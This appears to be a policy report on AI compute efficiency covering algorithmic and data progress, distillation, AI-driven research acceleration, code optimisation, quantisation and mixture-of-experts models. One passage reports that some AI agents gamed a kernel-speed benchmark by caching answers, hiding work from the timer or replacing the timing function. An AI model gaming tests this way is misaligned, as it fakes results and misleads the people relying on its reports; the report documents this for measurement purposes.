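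Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, studied the same distinction with hardware controls in mind. They call an advance "compute-independent" if it helps about equally at every scale and "compute-dependent" if most of its benefit appears in large runs. They classify layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range, and a better way of encoding word order as compute-independent. They classify the Transformer and mixture-of-experts models as compute-dependent. They then trained small language models of two sizes. The compute-independent methods together reduced the compute needed by a factor of up to 3.5. The compute-dependent methods made the smaller models worse and only matched the baseline as the models grew.

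Gundlach and colleagues treat the saving from mixture-of-experts models as a constant 2×, while Sanderson and colleagues estimate about 7× and expect the largest benefits above 10^23 FLOP. The higher estimate would favour large developers, but not only those with unlimited access to chips. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model, took 2.8 million GPU-hours to train on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia weakened to comply with export rules. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 30.8 million GPU-hours on H100s and performed no better. This elevenfold difference overstates DeepSeek's efficiency, because Llama 3.1-405B was unusually inefficient, and some people doubt DeepSeek's figures. It still suggests that a company under export controls could use a method whose savings depend on compute. However, DeepSeek's chief executive said the company's problem was the chip bans, not money.

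### Better data as the main source of savings

The switch from LSTMs to Transformers cannot explain the catch-up progress that Scher measured between 2023 and 2025, because nearly all the models compared were already Transformers. Better training data is a more likely cause. In a review for Epoch AI, Ho raises the possibility that most software progress comes from data quality, which would make "algorithmic progress" a misnomer. Millidge (2025) argues for this view in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, but adds that new attention designs, new optimisers and reinforcement learning had recently begun to contribute more.

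Patel and Han (2026) tested the idea directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe for building a model and one public collection of text. They trained models using different combinations of recipe and text, with budgets of 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The oldest text collection contained only web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, about nine billion tokens. The newest drew on the whole web and used a classifier trained to predict which pages improve a model. At 10^19 FLOP, the newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and the newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

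Switching both the data and the recipe from their 2019 versions to their 2025 versions gave a saving of 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years. Multiplying the separate savings of 12× and 3.7× would give 44×. As in the ablations, the combined saving was smaller than the product of the separate ones, so a government should be wary of forecasts that multiply a list of published improvements.

These results conflict with the finding about Transformers less than they seem to. Gundlach and colleagues did no experiments on data, and they measured how well models predict a fixed kind of text, whereas the benefits of better data appear mostly when a model has to answer questions. Patel and Han started from GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so the largest architectural gain had come before their period began. They also think the main value of newer recipes was to make very large runs possible,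 by preventing training from becoming unstable or running out of memory. Measurements of savings at 10^19 FLOP don't capture that benefit, which goes mainly to developers with many chips.

Data gains, by contrast, are available to almost anyone, since a run of 10^19 FLOP takes one H100 about seven hours and a filtered dataset can be copied. But Patel and Han give reasons to expect smaller gains from data in larger runs. Low-quality text harms a small model more than a large one, because the small model has less capacity. Strict filtering also leaves less text, which a large run would have to repeat dozens of times. Most of the datasets they tested were selected from the same archive of web pages, and the gains from selecting better within a fixed archive are limited. Synthetic data, which is written by models, might get around that limit, but Patel and Han did not test it.

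### How distillation works

Distillation is the most extreme case of better data, because a stronger model produces it. In ordinary pretraining, the text supplies one right answer for each next token. A stronger model, the "teacher", supplies a probability for every possible next token, and this tells the "student" which wrong answers were nearly right. Training adjusts the student to reduce

−Σ p(v) × ln q(v),

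where p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, q(v) is the student's, and the sum runs over all tokens. The expression is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match.

This version requires access to the teacher's probabilities, which anyone running an open-weight model has. Someone who uses the teacher through a company's website or programming interface usually gets only the finished text. The student can still learn from that text like any other, and it learns most when the answers include the working as well as the result.

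Training a student model on a teacher's answers takes far less compute than training the teacher. Suppose a teacher with 100 billion weights took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Generating 10 billion tokens of worked answers with it takes 2 × 10^21 FLOP, and training a student with 10 billion weights on those answers takes another 6 × 10^20 FLOP, or about 17 days on one H100. If the follower buys the answers from the teacher's developer, most of this computation runs on the developer's chips. The student must already be a competent language model, but a follower can download one. The student will also tend to match its teacher only on the kinds of question that the answers cover, which may be enough for someone who wants one dangerous skill.

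A leading developer has no stronger model to learn from. It can instead have its best model attempt many problems, keep the attempts that pass a check, such as proof verification or software tests, and train the model on those. The model can improve this way, but the process is closer to reinforcement learning than to copying, and producing all the failed attempts takes a lot of compute.

### What it costs to find a new method

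Peter Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examines 36 pretraining innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the compute used to develop each. About half could have been developed with at most eight H100s, or with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2. Compute caps alone are therefore unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But among the innovations that took substantial compute, the amount required doubled every year.

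Discovering the Transformer took little compute. According to Sanderson and colleagues, the larger of the two original models took 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP to train, which one H100 could now do in 16 hours. It translated about as well as a rival system that had taken more than 50 times as much compute to train. The method with the largest known scale-dependent gain therefore showed a clear advantage even in a training run that is very small by today's standards.

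Estimates of this kind probably understate the compute required, since published papers seldom include failed attempts or the larger tests that companies run before using a method in an expensive training run. The estimates also leave out methods that nobody has found. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some methods may hurt small models but help large ones, as the compute-dependent methods did in Sanderson and colleagues' experiments. A researcher with only a few chips would discard such a method after the first test.

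Large developers act as though experiments matter. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs and the rest to experiments, with similar proportions at Chinese companies. At that ratio, a research programme whose final run takes 10^26 FLOP uses 10^27 FLOP in total. A follower who learns the finished method needs 10^26 FLOP or less, while a project that has to make its own discoveries needs closer to 10^27.

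### When AI does the research

If AI systems can do the work of researchers, progress might depend less on how many skilled people a developer employs and more on how many AI researchers its chips can run. The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute and AI use.

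Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's internal capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it. It also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

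Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and the published figures cover well-specified tasks, which are easier to score than most real work.

Doubling the pace of AI progress requires a much larger speed-up of researchers' work. Capability grows through both software and training compute. If software normally supplies between half and two-thirds of the growth, software progress has to run 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Cotra widens that range to 2 to 3 times because both the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, the pace of software progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to speed up roughly four- to ninefold. Ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones are used up, which led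 Cotra to a rough figure of 10×. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12×. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* similarly estimates that a fourfold speed-up of labour would make AI progress about 1.75 times as fast.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80 percent figure. When AI makes researchers faster, a company has good reason to give them more compute for experiments, and METR's statement about training compute does not rule this out. Counting that extra compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half, which strengthens the case for rules that limit compute for research as well as for final training runs.

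### Whether progress could feed on itself

Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. A better algorithm lets the same chips do more research, which produces better algorithms. Whether this loop speeds up or slows down depends on the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of efficiency adds enough research to make the next doubling come sooner, while if r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

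A standard model from the economics of innovation makes this precise. Let A be efficiency and R research effort. The growth rate of A is proportional to

R^λ × A^(−β).

Here λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and r = λ/β. If doubling A lets fixed chips do twice as much research, R rises in proportion to A, and A's growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2 and each doubling of A takes about 7 percent less time than the one before. With the same λ and β = 0.75, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 11 percent longer.

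Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that one such number is not enough, because many copies of a weak AI researcher cannot do what a strong one can. AI has to become capable of more research tasks, or the tasks left to humans will limit progress. It also has to become more efficient at the tasks it can already do, or the same compute will be spread thinly over more tasks. The returns must therefore exceed 1 for both capability and efficiency. The central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, but both ranges extend well below 1. Progress became self-sustaining in 49 percent of simulations that drew each input from its plausible range.

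Whether a simulation became self-sustaining depended mostly on how fast efficiency is improving, a rate on which the estimates in the previous section disagree widely. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress became self-sustaining, compared with 85 percent of those with the fastest fifth.

Cunningham and colleagues are more cautious about the present. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if a one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain has been 9 percent since coding agents appeared, though they think it has been rising. They published this estimate in September, before METR's assessment.

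Both calculations treat compute for experiments lightly. Tadepalli's model counts only the compute that runs the AI researchers and leaves out what they need for experiments and training. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which Tadepalli uses in the later analysis, software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

A hundredfold increase in AI labour, with no more compute for experiments, would then speed up software progress about 13-fold. If experiments and labour substitute for each other less easily than this formula assumes, the speed-up could level off much sooner. Cunningham and colleagues report that the only attempt to measure this substitution, which used developers' spending, was inconclusive.

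Progress could also come in spurts, because AI may quickly improve some parts of training, such as code whose speed is easy to measure, and hardly improve others. If a part that AI cannot improve uses half the compute, eliminating the other half would only double overall efficiency. Data could become scarce as well, because AI systems may need millions of examples of people doing each kind of job. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that data shortages would slow an acceleration but not stop it.

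Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic's compute is also growing, so the finding is weak evidence of what would happen on fixed hardware.

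AI-run research has benefits as well as drawbacks for a group with few chips, because automation makes original research depend more on compute. Under Greenblatt's formula, a project with equally good human researchers and 1 percent of a leader's research compute would make software progress about an eighth as fast as the leader. Once AI does the research, the labour runs on chips too. The same project would then have 1 percent of the leader's labour as well as 1 percent of its compute for experiments, and would progress a hundredth as fast.

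Even if finding a more efficient method takes large amounts of compute, the method can still spread. A method that took 10^27 FLOP of experiments to find may fit in a few pages, and another developer who obtains those pages can skip the experiments. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". As AI takes over more of the research, the advantage of having many chips will depend more on how well companies keep such information secret.

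## How much speed is left unused in existing code

A developer can also save compute without a new training method, by rewriting code so that the same chips do the same arithmetic faster. Latent software slack is the extra speed that existing hardware could deliver if the code were better written. Some programs have a lot of it. If AI training did too, a government that judged a group's abilities by counting its chips could be wrong by a factor of thousands.

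### From six hours to less than half a second

In *There's plenty of room at the Top* (2020), Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues multiplied two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices (grids of numbers). They began with a short Python program and rewrote it in stages until it ran more than 60,000 times faster on the same server. Every version does the same 137 billion multiplications and additions (2 × 4,096³), so the whole speedup comes from the code.

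Schardl (2023), who co-wrote the article, divides the work into more stages when teaching the example and reaches a speedup of about 53,000×. FastCode slides with the same measurements also give each version's speed as a share of the server's peak arithmetic speed.

| Version | Running time (seconds) | Gain from this step | Total speed-up | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | | 1× | 0.001% |
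| Java | 2,387 | 8.8× | 9× | 0.007% |
| C | 1,156 | 2.1× | 18× | 0.014% |
| Loops reordered | 178 | 6.5× | 118× | 0.09% |
| Compiler optimisation switched on | 55 | 3.3× | 385× | 0.3% |
| Loops run in parallel | 3.04 | 18× | 6,921× | 5.4% |
| Matrices divided into blocks | 1.30 | 2.3× | 16,197× | 12.6% |
| Vector instructions, chosen by the compiler | 0.70 | 1.9× | 30,272× | 23.5% |
| Vector instructions, chosen by hand | 0.39 | 1.8× | 53,292× | 42% |

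Python is slow here because an interpreter reads the program as it runs and does a lot of bookkeeping for every multiplication. Java translates the program into processor instructions while it runs, and C does so beforehand. Reordering the loops makes the program read numbers in the order they are stored in memory. The processor fetches memory in blocks, and in the old order it used only one number from each block before moving on.

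The server has 18 processor cores, and the first five versions use only one of them. Using them all gives the 18-fold gain in the middle of the table. Dividing the matrices into blocks keeps the numbers in the small, fast memory on the processor, so the program fetches them from main memory less often. Vector instructions apply one operation to several numbers at once.

Hardly anyone writes AI software like the code in the first row. Intel's matrix library, which a Python program can call in one line, runs about as fast as the code in the last row.

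### How close AI training is to the limit

Training a language model consists mostly of multiplying large matrices. Developers write the program in Python, usually with a toolkit called PyTorch, but Python only calls the code that does the multiplications. Nvidia's engineers have tuned that code for each chip, so a training run starts near the bottom of the table, where little speed is left to gain.

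Utilisation measures how much. For a training run it is

FLOP the model needs ÷ (number of chips × seconds × peak FLOP per second of one chip).

Meta's H100 chips averaged about 35 percent of their peak speed while training Llama 3.1-405B. The model has 405 billion weights and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which takes 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP at six FLOP per weight per token. Meta used 30.8 million GPU-hours, or 1.1 × 10^11 seconds of chip time, so each chip averaged 3.4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. Meta reported 38 to 43 percent for the main stages of the run. Google reported 46 percent for PaLM, its 2022 large language model, and estimated about 21 percent for GPT-3. Developers seldom publish this figure for their newest models.

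If a run achieves a share u of the hardware's peak speed, perfect code would do the same arithmetic 1/u times as fast. A run at 40 percent utilisation can speed up by at most 2.5×. Software progress gives the same gain in less than five months at the central rate of 10× a year, or in ten months at the slow rate of 3×. Real improvements are smaller because no large run gets near 100 percent utilisation. Going from 40 to 50 percent gives 1.25×.

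A government can use the ceiling to estimate what a stock of chips could do. At 40 percent utilisation, 320 H100s do about 10^24 FLOP in three months. Better code could raise that to at most 2.5 × 10^24 in the same number format. A better algorithm could still get more capability out of the same number of operations.

Utilisation figures also don't show how much work goes into maintaining them. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, engineers have to work hard just to keep utilisation level as chips get faster and developers spread each run over more of them. A company whose utilisation stays at 40 percent for three years may have rewritten its code several times.

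### Why chips wait

A chip can only calculate with numbers that have arrived from memory. Huang, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *SOLAR*, use a standard formula for the shortest possible running time:

T = max(FLOP ÷ peak FLOP per second, bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth).

The program has to do all the arithmetic and move all the data. Even if it does both at the same time, the slower of the two determines how long it takes.

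An H100 does about 10^15 FLOP per second and its memory supplies about 3.35 × 10^12 bytes per second, so it needs roughly 300 operations per byte to stay busy. Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers takes about 1,370 operations per byte, so arithmetic speed is the limit. Adding the same matrices takes one operation for every six bytes, so memory speed is the limit. The addition involves about 8,000 times less arithmetic but still takes 30 microseconds, compared with 137 for the multiplication, and the chip runs at 0.06 percent of its peak. Rewriting the addition by itself can't raise that percentage.

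A programmer can join the addition to the step before it, so that the intermediate result never leaves the chip. This is called fusion. In a small example from Huang and colleagues, fusion cuts the data moved from 2.03 to 0.99 megabytes and the minimum time from 1.00 to 0.82 microseconds. After fusion, arithmetic is the bottleneck.

Ordinary code leaves much more speed unused than a large developer's training run does. Huang and colleagues, who work at Nvidia, compared the running time of plain PyTorch code with the theoretical minimum on 270 test problems. On average, single operations took 4.3 times the minimum, fragments of models 54.6 times and complete models 10.2 times. PyTorch's automatic compiler reduced the figure for complete models to 4.8 times. Some of the remaining gap cannot be closed, because the minimum assumes the chip has unlimited fast memory and never slows down to save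 power. The problems also include many small and dated models, so the results apply more to a student's project than to a training run on 10,000 chips.

A large run loses time in other ways. Chips have to exchange results with one another, the quick ones wait for the slow ones, and broken ones stop the run. Speeding up one part then does little for the whole. This is Amdahl's law: if a part takes a share p of the running time and becomes s times faster, the whole program becomes

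1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. However large s becomes, the gain stays below 1 ÷ (1 − p).

### Fewer bits per number

Developers can raise the ceiling itself by calculating with less precise numbers. The H100 does about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Nvidia's newer B200 doubles the rate again for 4-bit numbers. Smaller numbers also take up less memory and move faster. (Storing a finished model in fewer bits to run it cheaply is a related technique with different limits.)

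DeepSeek-V3 was trained mostly with 8-bit arithmetic. It uses 37 billion of its weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The run took 2.8 million GPU-hours, so each chip averaged about a third of its 16-bit peak speed but only a sixth of its 8-bit peak. Running at the full 8-bit peak would have made training up to six times faster, but DeepSeek could not have achieved all of that speedup because it kept some sensitive calculations in higher precision.

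Speed gains from lower precision will also run out, because rounding errors build up during training and a 4-bit number can take only 16 different values. If perfect code raised a run's utilisation from 40 percent to 100 and the run also moved from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers, it would be ten times as fast. No real run will reach that upper limit, which equals one year of software progress at the central rate.

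### What AI systems have recovered

In May 2025, Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to a program, a computer runs and scores each version, and the best ones become the starting point for the next round. AlphaEvolve made a matrix multiplication routine used to train Google's Gemini models 23 percent faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. Amdahl's law implies that the routine took only about 5 percent of the training time. AlphaEvolve also sped up an implementation of attention, the step in which a Transformer compares tokens, by up to 32.5 percent, and found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovered 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources worldwide. These gains are some of the firmest evidence on the subject because Google used them in its own data centres, but the two that apply to a whole system,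 in training time and in computing resources, are 1 percent or less.

Later work measured AI-written chip code against the hardware limit. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, collected 235 calculations from 124 AI models and had AI agents write fast code for them. The score is 0.5 for matching a baseline program and 1 for reaching the theoretical minimum. The agents' median score was 0.732, which means that the typical program removed about 63 percent of the gap between the two. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* later raised the best overall score on the benchmark from 0.699 to 0.754. (Overall scores are averages, so they aren't comparable with the median.)

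Existing code still seems to leave a lot of speed unused. Huang and colleagues applied their formula to the same benchmark and found that the best available programs took, on average, 10 to 36 times the theoretical minimum, depending on the type of calculation. Part of this gap is probably due to the fixed delay in starting each calculation, because many of them are short. The large multiplications that dominate training come much closer to the minimum.

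Some reported speed-ups are also fake. Lin and colleagues flagged 14.5 percent of the agents' submissions for gaming the test. Some agents saved the answer from the first run and returned it during the timed run, while others moved the work to where the timer could not measure it or replaced the timing function.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test the company runs before each model release. Anthropic gives the new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3× speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52× in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4×.

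The 52× speedup shows how quickly Claude has improved at this kind of work, but it does not mean that Anthropic can train its models 52 times faster. Anthropic warns against that reading because the result depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. The test also runs on ordinary processors instead of AI chips, according to Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*. It resembles the matrix example more than a frontier training run.

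### The GPT-2 speed contest

A public contest better shows how much speed is left once the starting code is good. In *Modded-NanoGPT*, Jordan (2024) invited anyone to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss on eight H100s as fast as possible, without changing the training text. The first program took 45 minutes. The record was under 3 minutes by January 2025 and 1.43 minutes (86 seconds) by March 2026. Recursive has since reported that its AI system cut the time from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds, which is 35 times faster than the first program.

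Nearly all of this speedup came from needing fewer operations. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates the FLOP used by each record and finds that everything else, including faster code and lower precision, contributed only about 1.1× between 2024 and 2026. A rough check using Jordan's figures gives a similar result. The time fell 15-fold, from 45 minutes to 3, while the training text needed fell 13.7-fold, from 10 billion tokens to 0.73 billion, leaving about 1.1× from other sources.

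The original program was already well tuned, so Gundlach also looked at the years before it. OpenAI's largest GPT-2 model cost an estimated $43,000 to $50,000 to train in 2019, and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reproduced it in 2024 for $672. Cheaper hardware explains about 10× of the drop and fewer operations about 3×, which leaves roughly 2.25× for better code and other gains in utilisation. The inputs are so uncertain that the true gain could be almost nothing or several times larger, but the estimate is consistent with the fact that utilisation cannot exceed 100 percent.

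Code improvements may account for a larger share of speedups as the easy algorithmic improvements run out. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists the improvements made in the summer of 2025. Changes to the learning method saved about 19 seconds. Engineering changes saved about 9 seconds, which was about a third of the total saving but only about 5 percent of the running time.

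The line between code and algorithm is not always clear. One of the largest gains, from 7.2 minutes to about 5, came when a contestant adopted a new PyTorch tool for attention. The tool is a piece of engineering, but it made it practical to use a pattern of attention that takes less compute because it skips many comparisons. Gundlach thinks much engineering has this enabling role. It does little to reduce the compute a given model needs, but the largest models could not run without it.

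METR (2026) sorted the first 77 records by originality. Shallow and moderate ideas, such as upgrading a library or adjusting a setting, produced about 21× of the 31× gained by March 2026. Four records credited an AI agent alongside a person, and none of them was a deep idea. One agent found that a setting had no effect in the compiled program, a bug that the human contestants had missed for months. A large developer's code surely contains similar mistakes, since this one went unnoticed in a small program that so many experts had examined.

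In July, METR (2026) estimated from interviews with two leading contestants that each further 1 percent improvement takes about 16 hours of skilled work, or $2,400. METR then had AI agents try to improve on a record of 85.56 seconds. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found only random variation, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found real improvements. The best agents achieved as much per dollar as people on budgets of up to about $3,000, but people did better on larger budgets. METR called the gains modest and noted that its set-up wasted money on experiments. Stronger models have come out since.

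### The new Fourier and multiplication algorithms

AI has also found ways to do classic calculations in fewer steps, a gain that the limit on utilisation does not rule out. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that on 6 October OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, and for multiplying large whole numbers. Both need very slightly fewer than n log n steps for an input of size n. The mathematician David Harvey, in a note on the multiplication algorithm, wrote that n log n was widely believed to be the best possible. On 24 November, OpenAI settled how many operations the Fourier transform needs in the standard "linear-circuit" model, in which each step may only add numbers or multiply them by constants. Andreas Maier's *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (December 2026)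 gives the minimum as about n√(log n) operations and says the proof-checking program Lean has verified the proof.

These are major results in theory, but such formulas leave out a constant factor that can determine which method is faster on real inputs. The November result improves on the old method by a factor proportional to √(log n). With logarithms to base 2, that is about 5.5 for a billion numbers, if both methods have the same constant. If the new method's constant is ten times larger, it becomes faster only when n exceeds 2^100, or about 10^30, far more numbers than all the world's computers can store. An earlier result in the same field, the 2019 multiplication algorithm by Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven, was the first to reach n log n steps, but their proof applied only to numbers of astronomical length.

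Memory also limits the possible speedup. A Fourier transform of a million numbers does only a few operations for each byte it moves, so an AI chip running one is usually waiting for data, and removing arithmetic saves little time. Speeding up Fourier transforms or the multiplication of huge integers would hardly matter for AI training anyway, because language models use almost none of their compute for either.

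Faster matrix multiplication would matter more. Volker Strassen found in 1969 that two matrices, each divided into four blocks, can be multiplied with seven block multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method recursively, three levels deep, removes a third of the multiplications, for a speedup of at most 1.5×. The extra additions and data movement cancel much of that gain, and rounding errors grow.

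### What old and ordinary machines could do

The essayist Gwern has collected cases in which better software made an old computer do what people thought needed a new one. By one estimate, a 1994 desktop computer running today's chess programs could have beaten the world champion, three years before IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue did. In SAT solving, which looks for values that satisfy a list of logical conditions, new programs on old machines outperform old programs on new ones. With better software, the world's ordinary computers might likewise be able to run much more capable AI than they do now.

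That last step is speculation, and the examples support it less than they seem to. Modern chess programs and SAT solvers mostly use better algorithms. The yearly estimates of AI software progress already include gains of that kind, so adding them again as slack would count them twice.

The matrix example suggests how far improvements to code alone can go. After all nine stages, the server does 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP per second. A training run of 10^24 FLOP, which 320 H100s can finish in three months, would need about 360,000 of these servers for the same time, or about 19 billion with the original Python program. Switching from 64-bit to 32-bit numbers would roughly halve the 360,000 but hardly change the 19 billion, because the Python program's running time goes to bookkeeping rather than arithmetic. The newest server processors have their own matrix units and are far faster, but a government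 can count them as it counts other new hardware.

A developer can also use slack only once. A program that has gone from 40 to 80 percent of peak cannot double its speed again this way, whereas finding one better algorithm does not rule out finding another. New chips reopen some of the gap because code tuned for older chips runs less efficiently on them. *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* predicts that gains from software will be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic" and will meet diminishing returns.

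Groups with inefficient code have the most to gain. A small team that runs its chips at 10 percent utilisation would quadruple its effective computing power by reaching the 40 percent that a large developer achieves. Until recently, that required scarce and expensive engineers. AI systems that write good chip code could make such gains routine, although nobody has yet published a measurement of a weak team catching up this way.

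## How trained models are made to run on less hardware

Someone who has a model's weights still needs chips that have enough memory to hold the model and can read that memory fast enough to answer in a reasonable time. Most methods of running models cheaply help with only one of these requirements. Some save a large company a great deal of money but do nothing for a person with one graphics card, so falling prices are a poor guide to who can run a model outside controlled compute.

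### Memory and speed

The memory a model needs is

number of weights × bytes per weight.

A model with 32 billion weights takes 64 GB of memory at 16 bits (two bytes) per weight. That fits on an H100, which has 80 GB, but not on any gaming card. At 4 bits per weight, the same model takes 16 GB and fits easily on Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card with 32 GB. A model with a trillion weights still takes 500 GB at 4 bits and 1 TB at 8 bits.

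To write one token, the chip has to read from memory every weight that the token uses. For a single user this sets a ceiling:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token.

The RTX 5090 reads about 1.8 TB per second, so it can generate at most about 110 tokens per second with the 16 GB version of the model. An H100 reads 3.35 TB per second and can generate at most about 50 tokens per second with the 64 GB version. At that speed, the H100 uses 0.3 percent of its peak arithmetic throughput. Actual speeds are lower. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, assumes that an H100 sustains about 75 percent of its rated bandwidth.

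### Quantisation

Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits, which reduces both the memory needed and the data read per token. A typical method divides the weights into groups of 128, picks a scale s for each group, and stores each weight w as the whole number

q = round(w/s).

When the model runs, the program multiplies q by s to recover roughly the original weight. With s = 0.1, a weight of 0.23 is stored as 2 and recovered as 0.2. More careful methods reduce the loss of accuracy from rounding without retraining the model. GPTQ adjusts the weights it has not yet rounded to make up for errors in the ones it has rounded, and AWQ protects the weights that affect the output most.

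*Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (Lian, Krichene and colleagues, 2026) tested such methods on open-weight reasoning models, using six sets of mathematics, science, coding and reasoning problems. The ranges below cover all the methods except simple rounding, which did much worse on the smaller model.

| Model | Bits per weight | Average accuracy | Extra reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 16 | 72.5% | |
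| Qwen3-4B | 4 | 70.7% to 73.2% | 5% to 12% |
| Qwen3-4B | 3 | 45.7% to 67.1% | 25% to 292% |
| Qwen3-30B | 16 | 74.8% | |
| Qwen3-30B | 4 | 74.1% to 77.3% | 4% to 14% |
| Qwen3-30B | 3 | 64.4% to 74.7% | 19% to 60% |

Each test had at most 100 questions, so differences of a point or two are not meaningful. Four-bit weights reduced accuracy only a little, while three-bit weights often reduced it a lot, especially in the small model. Other experiments found similar results. At four bits, *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that accuracy fell by at most 3.1 percentage points across five models with 3 to 14 billion weights. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) recommends 4-bit weights as lossless, although accuracy fell more on harder tasks. At three bits, *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) reports that AWQ lowered accuracy on a set of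 mathematics problems from 85.6 to 47.0 percent.

As the last column of the table shows, quantised models also tend to repeat and recheck their steps, which can cancel the gain in speed. Lian and colleagues found that the 4-bit code they tested generated tokens 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast as the 16-bit version. Yet Qwen3-4B took 292 seconds to finish one test at 4 bits, compared with 285 seconds at 16 bits.

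A developer can avoid much of the damage by simulating the rounding during training, so that the weights adapt to it. With this method, a 3-bit Qwen3-4B scored 68 percent, against 73 percent for the original. Developers of the largest open-weight models now do this themselves. The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, which has 2.8 trillion weights, lists 4-bit weights and rounding-aware training from the start of post-training. As with faster code, a developer can make this gain only once. The published file for such a model already includes the saving from 16 bits to 4, and going down to 3 bits would save only a quarter of the remaining memory.

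### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its layers into many small networks, the "experts", and a router picks a few of them for each token. Kimi K3 has 896 experts in a layer and picks 16. The chips read only the chosen experts, so the model runs much faster than expected for its size, but all the experts have to stay in memory because the router might pick any of them for the next token.

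The table compares the 32-billion-weight example with open-weight models described in *Kimi K2* (2025), *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) and the Kimi K3 model card. The two right-hand columns assume 4 bits for every weight.

| Model | Weights (billions) | Weights used per token (billions) | Memory | Read per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example without experts | 32 | 32 | 16 GB | 16 GB |
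| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 | 13 | 142 GB | 6.5 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552 | 16 | 276 GB | 8 GB |
| Kimi K2 | 1,000 | 32 | 500 GB | 16 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,600 | 49 | 800 GB | 24.5 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 2,800 | 104 | 1,400 GB | 52 GB |

(DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has another 196 billion weights in a look-up table, which can sit in a server's ordinary memory.)

Kimi K2 reads as much per token as the example but needs 31 times the memory. For a given amount of memory, a "dense" model, which uses all its weights for every token, would usually give better answers but run many times slower. Kimi K2's design therefore suits anyone with plenty of memory, even if it isn't the expensive kind. A server processor with twelve channels of ordinary memory reads about 460 GB per second, so it could run Kimi K2 at up to 29 tokens per second without an AI chip. It would be slow to process long prompts, because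 that takes a lot of arithmetic and such processors do little of it per second. Export controls on AI chips do not cover such a machine.

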